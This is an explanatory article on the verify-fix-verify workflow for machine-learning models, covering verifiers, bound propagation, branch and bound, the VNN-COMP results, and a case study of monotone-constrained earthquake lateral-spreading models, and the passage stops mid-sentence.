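# The verify-fix-verify workflow for machine-learning models that must meet specifications

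## What is the verify-fix-verify workflow?

Verify-fix-verify is a way of developing a machine-learning model that has to satisfy stated rules. Engineers train the model, then run a program that either proves each rule or returns an input on which the model breaks it. If the program finds such an input, they change the model and run the program again. The method grew out of techniques for checking computer hardware and software. Engineers now apply it to neural networks, controllers and tree ensembles (models that add up the outputs of many decision trees).

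An example from earthquake engineering shows why ordinary testing is not enough. In a strong earthquake, wet ground can liquefy and slide sideways toward a river bank or another free edge, a process called lateral spreading. A model that predicts where this will happen should never predict less danger as the shaking grows, other things being equal. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) describes an earlier model, trained on data from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, that was about 84% accurate but still broke this rule for some inputs.

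The accuracy figure could not have revealed the fault. Accuracy is an average over test examples, and the inverted predictions barely changed it because they lay where the data were sparse. A test also compares the prediction for one site with what happened there, while the rule compares two predictions for the same site under weaker and stronger shaking. A model could therefore be right on every test example and still break the rule for inputs between those examples.

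### Definitions

A *specification* is a precise rule that a model's outputs must satisfy for every input in a stated *domain*. It may consist of several properties. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write each property as a pair of sets, X for the inputs and Y for the permitted outputs. The model f has the property if

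for all x ∈ X, f(x) ∈ Y.

Kumar's rule that the model must not predict spreading where the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres fits this form directly. X is the set of all inputs with groundwater below that depth, and Y is the set of all scores of zero or less, since the model predicts spreading when its score is positive. The shaking rule compares two inputs, which makes it a *relational specification*. It requires that f(x) ≤ f(x′) for all x and x′ that differ only in shaking, with x′ the more strongly shaken. This rule fits the same form if the pair (x, x′) is treated as a single input and f(x′) − f(x) as the output, which must be zero or more.

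The choice of domain matters as much as the rule. Kumar checked peak ground accelerations between 0.33 and 0.57 g (where g is the acceleration of gravity), and a proof over that range does not cover a site shaken at 0.6 g.

A *counterexample* is an input in the domain for which the model breaks the specification, that is, some x ∈ X with f(x) ∉ Y. A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that the specification holds on the whole domain and otherwise looks for a counterexample. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes three possible outcomes: a proof, a counterexample, or "unknown", for instance because time ran out. A *falsifier* is a faster program that only searches for counterexamples. If it finds none, the model may still break the specification.

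A verifier is *sound* if every rule it reports as proved does hold. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a real counterexample. The solver that Kumar ran on tree ensembles is complete. DeepPoly, the neural-network verifier that Dong and colleagues build on, computes outer bounds on the network's possible outputs, so it may fail to prove a rule that holds.

Some papers on repair use the word "sound" differently. Boetius and colleagues start from a function s that is zero or positive exactly when an output is permitted. The property then holds if and only if the minimum of s(f(x)) over X is not negative. Evaluating any one input gives an upper bound on that minimum, and an input with a negative value is a real counterexample. They call a search sound if its upper bounds are valid, which in practice means that its counterexamples are real. A falsifier is sound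 in this sense, although it can never prove that the property holds. Their notion of completeness protects against a false "proved", because a complete search is certain to find a counterexample whenever one exists.

Bugs in a verifier's software can make it unsound. On most benchmarks, if no tool has found a counterexample, nobody can tell whether a "proved" result is correct. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) therefore includes SoundnessBench, whose designers planted counterexamples that standard falsifiers struggle to find. A verifier that returns "proved" on one of those instances is unsound.

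### The five steps

Kumar divides the workflow into five steps.

1. Engineers train a model on labelled data for accuracy alone. The result is an ordinary model with no rule imposed on it.
2. They give the verifier this model, the domain and the specification. For each property they get back a proof or a counterexample.
3. They analyse the counterexamples and arrive at a diagnosis, meaning a view of which constraint or correction the model needs.
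4. They apply a fix that follows from the diagnosis and obtain a changed model. Kumar names monotone constraints, which force the output to move in only one direction as a given feature grows; edits to the curve through which a feature contributes to the score, in models built from such curves; and retraining with different settings.
5. They run the verifier on the changed model. Proofs of all the properties end the work, and any remaining counterexample starts another round of analysis and repair.

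The third step is the least mechanical. In ordinary programming, a counterexample usually leads the programmer to a bug, but Dong and colleagues observe that using a verification result to improve a neural network is far more complicated. A counterexample shows that the rule fails at one point, but not how widely or why it fails. Kumar used the locations of the counterexamples to diagnose the failure. Two of them were at the edge of regions with little training data, which suggested that the model had generalized poorly there. These two also broke rules that no constraint on a single feature can express, a sign that the most convenient fix would not be enough.

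A fix can change the data as well as the training algorithm. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), a survey of how developers gather evidence that a model is safe to use, treats a failed formal check like a failed test. After either one, developers go back to the data, the training, or both.

The fifth step is necessary because the fix produces a new function, which the old proofs do not cover. A replacement network trained from scratch would also need verification because, as Dong and colleagues note, nothing guarantees that it is safe.

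### Constraints without a check, and tests on samples

An engineer who knows the rules in advance might build them into the training and skip the verifier. Kumar's main objection is that nobody then learns whether the constraints were sufficient. For the groundwater rule, for example, a monotone constraint can make the score fall steadily as the groundwater gets deeper, but it doesn't set the level of the score, which is what the rule concerns. The score may still be positive at 5.01 metres if the site is close to a river and the shaking is strong. In Kumar's study, a model with monotone constraints on three features satisfied the shaking rule but broke the other three, and only the second check revealed this.

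The case for using constraints alone is stronger when the constraint enforces exactly the rule being checked. A monotone constraint on shaking guarantees that the model follows the shaking rule, provided the training software works as intended, and Kumar used this constraint to fix the model's violations of that rule. Here the engineer mainly learned from the loop that the unconstrained model had the fault, which is still useful to know because constraints can reduce accuracy.

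Testing on samples works with any model and any rule, but it cannot prove that no violation exists. Kumar compared it with a solver on the rule that the model should not predict spreading at weakly shaken sites more than 2.5 kilometres from the nearest free edge. Testing a grid of 1.6 billion points, with 200 values for each of the four features, took 184 seconds and found no violation. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The grid missed the violations because they lay in a strip about 5 metres wide along the distance axis, and its points were more than 16 metres apart.

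Random sampling instead bounds how often violations occur. If N independent draws contain no violation, then with 95% confidence violations make up less than roughly 3/N of the sampled distribution. That is enough for some purposes. In Kumar's example, the strip is tiny and the model's predicted probability of spreading at the counterexample was only 54%, so an engineer might reasonably ignore the violation. A bound on frequency is much less useful when a single rare failure is unacceptable, when an adversary chooses the inputs, or when the model will receive inputs from a different distribution.

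### Where the workflow comes from

One well-known automatic loop driven by counterexamples comes from hardware checking. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes a way to check designs with too many possible states to explore directly. The method first merges states to get a smaller, coarser model that allows every behaviour of the original design and some extra ones. If a rule holds for the coarse model, it also holds for the design. If the rule fails, the method tests whether the counterexample is real or "spurious", meaning that it appears only because states were merged.

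A small example is a traffic light whose green and yellow states have been merged into "go". The coarse model can stay on "go" forever, which the real light cannot do. The method responds to such a spurious counterexample by splitting a merged state and checking again. On a Fujitsu circuit design of about 500 latches that two existing tools could not handle, it found a subtle error after three such refinements. This loop changes the model used for checking, while the design stays the same until an engineer corrects it.

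Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), turned the loop on the program itself. A programmer writes a partial program with holes in it, plus a plain and slow version that defines the correct behaviour. The task is to find values c for the holes such that

there exists c such that, for all x, S(x, c) = P(x),

where S is the partial program and P the plain one. One solver proposes a c that works on the inputs collected so far. Another looks for an input on which the completed program still goes wrong, and that input joins the collection. The approach, now known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, relies on what Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, calls an empirical hypothesis: for most problems a small set of inputs pins down the solution. For part of the AES encryption cipher, the procedure worked out more than 1,024 integer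 constants after analysing about 600 candidates.

If c stands for a model's weights and a specification replaces the equation, the same formula describes the goal of verify-fix-verify, which is to find weights that satisfy the specification on every input. The loop must end for these programs because they have finitely many inputs, but it isn't guaranteed to end for a model with real-valued inputs.

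In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella combined checking and retraining of a neural network in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. The network had three hidden neurons and learned from 141 simulated examples to predict the position of a robot arm along one axis from its six joint angles. All the training positions lay within 0.35 metres of the centre, and the predictions were supposed to stay within that range too. The typical error on unseen examples was 0.024 metres, which they considered very satisfactory. Yet the tightest range they could prove was ±0.575 metres, and at ±0.55 metres their tool found inputs for which the predictions fell outside the range.

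Pulina and Tacchella then retrained the network on spurious counterexamples, the points where a coarse version of the network left the permitted range but the network itself did not. Adding one such point, labelled with the correct position from the simulator, tightened the provable range to ±0.4 metres, and adding a second tightened it to ±0.355 metres. In each round, ten control networks got a random point instead, and all did worse. The automated version, which used the network's own answers as labels instead of the simulator's, reached ±0.45 metres. This evidence comes from a single very small network, and they had no theoretical explanation for the effect. They also reported that after adding even one example and retraining, they sometimes could no longer prove a bound they had proved before.

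A few years later, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) used a related loop for tree ensembles in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. They used an exact solver to compute the smallest change to an image of a handwritten digit that flips the model's answer. To repair the model, they switched to a faster approximate search, generated more than 11 million altered images and added them during training. The resulting model was much harder to fool and no less accurate. They aimed to measure and improve robustness, so they set no fixed pass-or-fail rule for the model.

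The practice is thus older than the name "verify-fix-verify", and it has had several other names. *Automated Support For Diagnosis and Repair*, an article on conventional software, describes the "verify-diagnose-repair cycle" as common practice among engineers; its approach needed 11 rounds to repair the specification of a safety system for a nuclear plant. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) uses "continuous verification cycle" for retraining neural networks to satisfy a property. The usual term in work on neural networks is "counterexample-guided repair", under which Boetius and colleagues group eight earlier papers, starting with Pulina and Tacchella's. Kumar uses "verify-fix-verify" without crediting the phrase to anyone.

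## How does a verifier find a violation or prove that there is none?

A verifier works on the negation of the specification. It can't confirm the rule at one input after another, because the domain usually contains infinitely many inputs. It looks instead for a single input that breaks the rule. If P(x) means that the model obeys the rule at x, then

not (for all x ∈ X, P(x)) ⇔ there exists x ∈ X such that not P(x).

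For the groundwater rule, the verifier searches for a site with groundwater deeper than 5 metres and a positive score. Many solvers return "sat" (satisfiable) if such a site exists and "unsat" if none does, so "unsat" proves the rule. To reach that result, the solver has to analyse the model's formula, using a method that depends on the kind of model.

### Tree ensembles

A decision tree is a series of threshold tests that ends in a number. Kumar writes each tree as a nested if-then-else expression and the score of the whole ensemble as a constant plus the sum of the trees:

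f(x) = β₀ + h₁(x) + … + h_T(x).

The verifier passes this expression to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be made true and, if so, gives values that make it true. The formula combines the domain limits, the negated rule and the expression for f. The solver is complete for tree ensembles because the formula contains only comparisons with constants and sums of constants.

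Kumar illustrates the search with two small trees. The first tests groundwater depth and shaking, and the second tests the distance to the nearest free edge:

h₁ = if depth < 2.5 then (if shaking < 0.42 then 0.3 else 0.5) else (if shaking < 0.42 then −0.1 else 0.05)

h₂ = if distance < 1.0 then 0.2 else −0.3

The solver looks for an input with depth > 5 and h₁ + h₂ > 0. A depth above 5 metres rules out the first half of h₁, which leaves four possible sums:

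| | Distance below 1 km | Distance 1 km or more |
|---|---|---|
| Shaking below 0.42 g | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| Shaking 0.42 g or more | 0.25 | −0.25 |

One positive sum is enough to show a violation. With strong shaking and a short distance, the output is 0.25, and the solver returns a matching input, such as a depth of 5.5 metres, a distance of 0.5 kilometres and shaking of 0.45 g. Every site with deep groundwater within 1 kilometre of the edge breaks the rule here, but an engineer could not tell that from this one counterexample. If the leaf value 0.2 were −0.1 instead, all four sums would be negative. The solver would then return "unsat", and the four cases would prove that none of the infinitely many possible inputs breaks the rule.

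Kumar's real model had 100 trees with 2,380 leaves in total. The number of possible combinations is enormous, but constraints such as depth > 5 remove many branches at once, and checking a single-input rule typically took under 5 seconds. The encoding has to match the model exactly. For example, the training software stores the constant β₀ separately from the trees, and leaving it out would shift every score. Kumar therefore ran each counterexample through the original model to confirm it.

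### Exact encodings of neural networks

In a ReLU network, each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). The unit is either inactive, with output 0, or active, with output z. The network is linear over any set of inputs that produce the same state in every unit. It therefore has finitely many linear pieces, much as a tree ensemble has finitely many constant regions.

An SMT encoding states the choice for each unit directly: either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z ≥ 0 and y = z, where y is the output. A mixed-integer program expresses the same choice with a switch a that must be 0 or 1. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the constraints are

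y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. The solver then looks for an input and a setting of all the switches that satisfy these constraints together with the negated rule.

Both encodings are exact, but n undecided units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* that exact encoding can be very slow and does not scale to large networks. Most current tools therefore start with a method that needs less computation.

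### Bound propagation

Bound propagation computes a range that is certain to contain the network's output. If the whole range is acceptable, the rule holds. A small example is the network

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x in [−1, 1],

with the rule f(x) ≤ 1. The function is just the absolute value of x, so the rule is true.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so each ReLU lies in [0, 1] and their sum lies in [0, 2]. This gives f ≤ 2, which is correct but does not prove f ≤ 1. The bound is loose because the method treats the two units as independent, although x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time for the sum to reach 2.

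Linear bounds keep that connection. For a unit whose z can be negative or positive, the verifier replaces the bent ReLU curve with a triangle around it. Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, give its three sides as

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The mixed-integer constraints above become the same triangle if the switch a can take any value between 0 and 1. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives f ≤ 1.

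The bounds are usually looser for deeper networks, because each triangle includes points that are not on the ReLU curve. They can then cross the permitted limit even though the network's output never does, which causes a false alarm. Some verifiers, such as α-CROWN, tighten the bounds by adjusting the triangles. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU curve, so it can serve as a lower bound, and α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest final bound.

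Bounding each unit separately limits how tight the bounds can be, whatever slopes are chosen. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, bound a few selected units jointly, since doing this for all units takes a lot of computation. With this addition, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more problems on networks that classify handwritten digits. The method in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) outperformed several verifiers that search through subproblems, although it does no such search itself. That comparison covers only the paper's own benchmarks, but it suggests that better bounds can replace much of the search.

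### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately. Suppose the verifier in the example uses plain intervals and splits at x = 0. On [0, 1], the value −x is never positive, so ReLU(−x) = 0 and f ≤ 1. On [−1, 0], the same argument applies with the two units swapped. The halves cover the whole domain, so the rule holds.

A split at x = 0.1 would have worked less well, because the verifier would have to split again. The right-hand part passes, but the interval bound on [−1, 0.1] is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. In a large network, the choice of splits can decide whether the search finishes in time. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added lookahead to two verifiers, so that they choose each split based partly on what would follow from it. The verifiers solved up to 57% more instances.

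*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes two kinds of split. A verifier can divide the input region or fix the state of a unit that could be either active or inactive. In the example, both splits have the same effect because the two units switch at x = 0. Dividing the input region suits networks with few inputs, while tools usually split on units for large networks. If the verifier fixes the state of every unit, the remaining problem is linear and a linear program solves it exactly, so the search must end given enough time.

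Zhang and colleagues trace such a search on a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, whose output O must satisfy O + 2.5 ≥ 0. A positive bound for a part of the problem proves that the rule holds there. The bound for the whole problem was −2.1, but the supposed counterexample was a false alarm, because it obeyed the rule when the verifier ran the network on it. The verifier then split the problem into two parts, with bounds of −1.8 and −2.0, and both gave false alarms. It split each of these in two. Two of the four new parts had bounds of 0.4, which proved the rule there. The third had a bound of −0.3 and gave another false alarm. The fourth had a bound of −1.4 and contained a real counterexample, which ended the search after seven bound computations.

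A search that had split the part with −2.0 first would have needed only five. Zhang and colleagues built a verifier that starts with the parts most likely to contain a counterexample. On small colour images it was up to 80 times faster than existing tools, with the largest gains on rules that turned out to be false. The order matters much less for a true rule, because the verifier has to prove the rule for every part.

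Branch and bound also suits graphics processors. The verifier α,β-CROWN includes the conditions from each split in the bound computation, so it can handle thousands of parts at once without solving a linear program for each, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes.

### Rules that compare two inputs

Engineers usually check a relational specification, such as monotonicity, by giving the verifier two copies of the model. Khedr and Shoukry do this for a fairness rule that requires the same decision for any two people who differ by at most δᵢ in each feature i. If δᵢ is zero for every feature except a sensitive attribute such as gender, changing that attribute alone must never change the decision.

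Their *product network* takes both people as one long input. Each layer has the weight matrix

[ W 0 ]
[ 0 W ]

where W is the original layer's matrix. The zeros keep the copies from influencing each other. A final layer computes |h(x) − h(x′)|, where h is the decision, 0 or 1. It needs only ReLU units, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), the function from the worked example. A counterexample is a pair of similar people for whom this output is above zero, and an ordinary neural-network verifier can search for one.

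*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) extends the idea to more kinds of rules. It adds a small hand-built network in front of the copies to generate the inputs that a rule compares, and another behind them to test whether the outputs comply. For a sensitive attribute with five possible values, the front network would generate five versions of one person's data, and the verifier would check five copies of the model at once.

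Boetius and Leue also point out that such rules can make a model useless. If any two inputs that lie close together must get the same class, the whole domain must get one class, because a chain of small steps connects any input to any other. The fairness rule above has the same problem if δᵢ is positive for a continuous feature such as income, because the decision then cannot depend on income at all. They avoid this by limiting how much the scores may change, or by adding a class for inputs near a decision boundary.

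The second copy makes the check slow. In Kumar's study, the direct two-copy check of the shaking rule on the constrained model took 480 seconds. For tree ensembles, a faster method is to check each tree separately.

### Why exact verification is hard

Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is an *NP-complete* problem. It is in NP because, given a guess of which units are active, solving a linear program quickly shows whether any input that activates exactly those units breaks the rule. It is complete because every other problem in NP can be translated into it.

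Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives one such translation, starting from the standard problem 3-SAT. The task there is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause has a form such as "a or b or not c". Wurm's network has one input z per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the variable itself it computes

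2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1),

which is 0 up to z = ½ and rises to 1 at z = 1. A mirror image of this expression represents "not". The next layer adds the three values in each clause and caps the sum at 1, and the output adds up the clauses. For true-or-false inputs, the output is therefore the number of clauses that hold. Inputs between 0 and 1 give no advantage, since rounding them never lowers the output.

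A ReLU network with only 4n + 2m + 1 units can encode a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses. The rule "the output is always below m" then has a counterexample exactly when some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on 3-SAT and every other problem in NP, and nobody knows whether such a method exists.

Strictly speaking, finding a counterexample is the NP-complete problem. Proving that there is none is the complementary problem, which is co-NP-complete. Wurm shows that monotonicity and a form of individual fairness are also co-NP-complete to verify, so the second copy makes the check slower in practice but doesn't move it into a harder class.

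These results concern the worst case. They don't show that a particular network is hard to verify, and many are not.

### ACAS Xu and the current tools

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Katz and colleagues introduced its 45 networks as a verification benchmark in 2017. Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. Five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible advice, which is either "clear of conflict" or one of four turns. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One of the benchmark's ten properties requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

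Checking the properties on the networks they apply to gives 186 instances. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that three tools have now solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. ACAS Xu is therefore no longer a hard test of verifiers, but the 47 violations still make it a useful test of repair methods.

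The competition's main track contained 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. Many properties concerned local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given input must not change the predicted class. Others set limits on an output, required monotonicity, or concerned a controller's stability or a power grid's physical limits. The table gives the results of the four leading tools and of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one.

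| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share of instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% |

Vibecheck was new in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It came within two percentage points of a tool that builds on years of published research.

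SuperSimple searches for counterexamples with a standard attack, then tries to prove the rule with linear bounds, without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. This suggests using a quick search in the early rounds of verify-fix-verify, when the model still has obvious faults, and running the slower verifier only once the search finds no counterexamples.

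A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. On two small vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, it solved 123 of 200 instances. On networks for recognizing traffic signs whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36.

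Relational rules are also becoming easier to state, because a new version of the competition's file format lets a specification refer to several networks, or to the same one more than once. The organizers used it for 50 monotonicity checks on ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found a counterexample in every one.

The 94% figure may overstate an engineer's chance of success on a new problem, because the people who proposed the benchmarks also set the time limits, and the competing teams voted on which benchmarks went into the main track and could tune their tools to them. However, some benchmarks leave out the easiest cases, which lowers the figure.

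### When the verifier returns "unknown"

If a verifier returns "unknown" because it timed out or its bounds were too loose, the result does not count as a pass, and the engineer has no counterexample to diagnose.

In one of the competition's benchmarks, timeouts made it impossible to tell which of two networks was more robust. The benchmark's designer had trained image classifiers to be provably robust and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties per network, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. The verifier proved robustness in 66.0% of cases for one network and timed out in 6.6%. For a wider version of that network, it proved robustness in 60.3% and timed out in 14.3%. The true share of robust cases could therefore be anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6% for the first network and from 60.3% to 74.6% for the second.

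If a run doesn't finish, the engineer can allow more time or use a tool with tighter bounds. The regions that branch and bound has already settled stay settled, so the engineer can also examine the remaining regions or exclude them from the domain. Loose bounds still prove a weaker rule. In the worked example, the intervals proved f ≤ 2, which might be good enough for the application.

Another option is to change the model so that it is easier to verify. A timeout can result from how the weights express a function rather than from the function itself. For example, the competition's Relusplitter benchmark contains networks rewritten to be harder to verify while computing exactly the same outputs. Some training methods instead aim for networks with tight bounds, which are easier to verify. A fix that makes the model obey the rule can therefore still fail in practice if the new weights are too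 hard for the verifier to check.

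## What happened when the workflow was applied to an earthquake-hazard model?

Kumar trained models on data from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake and checked them against four rules about lateral spreading. The unconstrained models broke all four. The published work ended with the most heavily constrained model, which provably satisfied three rules but still violated the fourth.

### Data, rules and models

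The dataset covers 7,291 sites near the Avon River. According to *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026), earlier researchers measured ground movement from remote-sensing images and labelled a site as spreading if the ground had moved sideways by more than 0.3 metres. By that definition, 3,055 sites spread and 4,236 did not.

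Kumar's models use four features: groundwater depth w in metres, distance d to the nearest free edge in kilometres, slope s in percent, and peak ground acceleration p in units of g. From these a model computes a score f, and the predicted probability of spreading is 1/(1 + e^(−f)). A positive score therefore means a probability above 50%. The four specifications are:

- A (groundwater): if w > 5, then f(w, d, s, p) ≤ 0.
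- B (shaking): if p ≤ p′, then f(w, d, s, p) ≤ f(w, d, s, p′).
- C (distance): if d > 2.5 and p < 0.35, then f(w, d, s, p) ≤ 0.
- D (flat ground): if s < 0.1, d > 2.5 and p < 0.35, then f(w, d, s, p) ≤ 0.

The domain covers groundwater depths of 0.37 to 6.05 metres, distances of 0 to 3.29 kilometres, slopes of 0 to 10.5% and accelerations of 0.33 to 0.57 g. It includes all but two of the 7,291 sites.

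Rule B follows from soil dynamics and should hold anywhere, but the limits in the other rules are local judgements. Earlier research found that liquefaction has negligible effects at the surface when groundwater lies deeper than 3 to 4 metres, and Kumar chose 5 metres to be cautious. The distance limit of 2.5 kilometres exceeds the farthest documented spreading in Christchurch, and the weakest shaking at any confirmed spreading site was 0.37 g. Rule D adds a condition to C, so every model that satisfies C also satisfies D, though a count such as "three of four" treats them as separate rules. Kumar kept D as a diagnostic, to see whether a model that breaks C does so even on flat ground.

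Kumar used two kinds of model. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, and each new tree reduces the errors that the earlier ones left. An *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) learns in a similar way but keeps the features apart. Its score is

f = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

with one curve for each feature and one table for each pair of features. An engineer can plot every curve and table and see what the model has learned about, say, groundwater.

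### The first check

The unconstrained XGBoost model had 100 trees and correctly classified 82.5% of the test sites. The solver found a counterexample to each of the four rules, taking less than a second per rule. The counterexample to rule A was a site with groundwater at 5.001 metres and a 52% probability of spreading. For rule B, an increase in shaking from 0.42 to 0.52 g lowered the score by 0.15. The counterexamples to rules C and D were two nearly identical sites, both 2.501 kilometres from the nearest free edge, with a 54% probability of spreading.

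The unconstrained EBM, with 80.1% accuracy, also broke all four rules. Its counterexample to A was more serious, with an 84% probability of spreading at a site 5 metres from the edge. The groundwater curve lowered the score there, but distance, slope and shaking together raised it by more. Checking an EBM took longer than checking XGBoost because its pair tables turn into about 23,400 if-then-else expressions. Finding a counterexample to C took 1,331 seconds for the EBM and 0.19 seconds for XGBoost.

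Rules C and D failed where the model had almost no training data. Only four training sites met the conditions of C, and one of those also met the conditions of D. None of the four spread. The positive scores came from tree splits the algorithm had chosen to fit other sites.

B fails for a different reason, which is that the data themselves suggest the wrong trend. Hsiao and colleagues examined an EBM they had trained on data from the same earthquake, with elevation as a fifth feature. The training data contained 35 sites with groundwater shallower than 1.2 metres and shaking above 0.51 g, where one would expect the most spreading, yet only two of them spread. The researchers suspect that the soil at the other sites was a type that resists liquefaction. Soil type was not among the features, so the training algorithm could fit these sites only by lowering the score for strong shaking.

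One site in the study lay 90 metres from the river, experienced 0.52 g and did not spread. The EBM classified it correctly, but only because its table for distance and shaking contributed −3.7 to the score, as if strong shaking near a river made the ground safer. Rule B concerns the same site under stronger shaking, but the data compare different sites with different soils, so a model can gain accuracy on these data by breaking the rule.

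### How monotone constraints act while trees grow

For the fix, Kumar retrained the model with monotone constraints. The XGBoost documentation page *Monotonic Constraints* defines an increasing constraint on a feature exactly as rule B does for shaking.

The training algorithm enforces this while it builds each tree. At every node, it considers possible splits, such as "shaking below 0.42 g", and computes the value each side would get. If a split on a constrained feature would put those values in the wrong order, the algorithm rejects it, as a participant explains in *Monotone models*, a developers' thread that Garve opened.

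Even after the algorithm rejects bad splits, splits further down the tree could still push a value on the low side above one on the high side. The algorithm therefore also limits the values below each split. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) describes how LightGBM, another boosting program, did this. If a split gives 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right, the program takes the midpoint, 0.45. Every later value on the left must stay at or below 0.45, and every later value on the right must stay at or above it.

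This guarantees the right order but also forbids some predictions that would break no rule. In an example from Auguste and colleagues, some points on the left have a true value of 0.7 and the points directly to their right have a value of 0.8. Predicting 0.7 for the left points would be allowable, but the midpoint caps the prediction at 0.45. They propose a slower method that tracks exactly which leaves face each other, which allows the 0.7.

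Each finished tree is monotone in the constrained feature, so their sum is too. This guarantees that the model meets B, but not A, C and D, which limit the score's value rather than the direction in which it changes. Adding 10 to the constant β₀ of a monotone model would keep it monotone, but the model would then predict spreading at practically every site, including those with groundwater at 6 metres.

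Constraints can also fail to change what a model has learned. In Garve's thread, an EBM developer gives the example of a dataset with two copies of a feature, only one of which is constrained. The constraint holds for that copy, but the model's use of the other copy cancels its effect. The developers therefore recommend, in InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, correcting the curves after training instead. They make an exception for physical systems in which the relationship is certain to be monotone, and the effect of shaking is a good candidate. Even so, B compares sites that agree in all other features, so a proof of B does not rule out that the inverted trend survives in part through features that vary with shaking.

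### The later checks

Kumar first retrained XGBoost with three constraints, which required the score to fall with groundwater depth, fall with distance, and rise with shaking. Kumar then trained two EBMs, one constrained on shaking alone and the other on all four features.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | broken | broken | broken | broken | 82.5% |
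| XGBoost, three constraints | broken | proved | broken | broken | 69.3% |
| EBM, unconstrained | broken | broken | broken | broken | 80.1% |
| EBM, shaking constrained | broken | proved | broken | broken | 70.5% |
| EBM, all four constrained | broken | proved | proved | proved | 67.2% |

The constrained XGBoost model still predicted spreading at a site with groundwater at 5.014 metres, because the site was only 11 metres from the edge. In the fully constrained EBM, the solver found a similar site 3 metres from the edge, with groundwater at 5.003 metres, a 2.5% slope and 0.46 g. Its score was 0.012, or a probability of 50.3%.

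For the EBMs, going from one constraint to four was enough to satisfy C and D. The training did not guarantee this, so the engineer needed the solver to find out. Kumar reports no XGBoost model with all four constraints, so it is unclear whether the same fix would have worked for XGBoost.

The published cycle ended here, with specification A still violated. Kumar names two possible next steps, adding training data based on the counterexamples and clamping the model's output, but did not try either.

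### Proving the shaking rule one tree at a time

Kumar proved rule B for the constrained XGBoost model in two ways. The direct check, with two copies of the whole model, took 480 seconds. The faster proof uses the fact that the score is a sum,

f(x) = β₀ + g₁(x) + … + g_M(x).

If two sites x and x′ differ only in that the shaking is stronger at x′, and gₘ(x) ≤ gₘ(x′) for every tree m, then adding these inequalities gives f(x) ≤ f(x′). This lets the solver check each of the 100 trees separately. The checks took 0.6 seconds in total, about 1/800 of the time the direct proof took, and the result is just as certain.

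The condition is sufficient but not necessary. One tree may fall by 0.1 at some level of shaking while another rises by 0.3 at the same level, and the sum still rises. Hu, Aramideh and colleagues (2023), in *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost*, use a test function that shows the same effect for models with pair terms:

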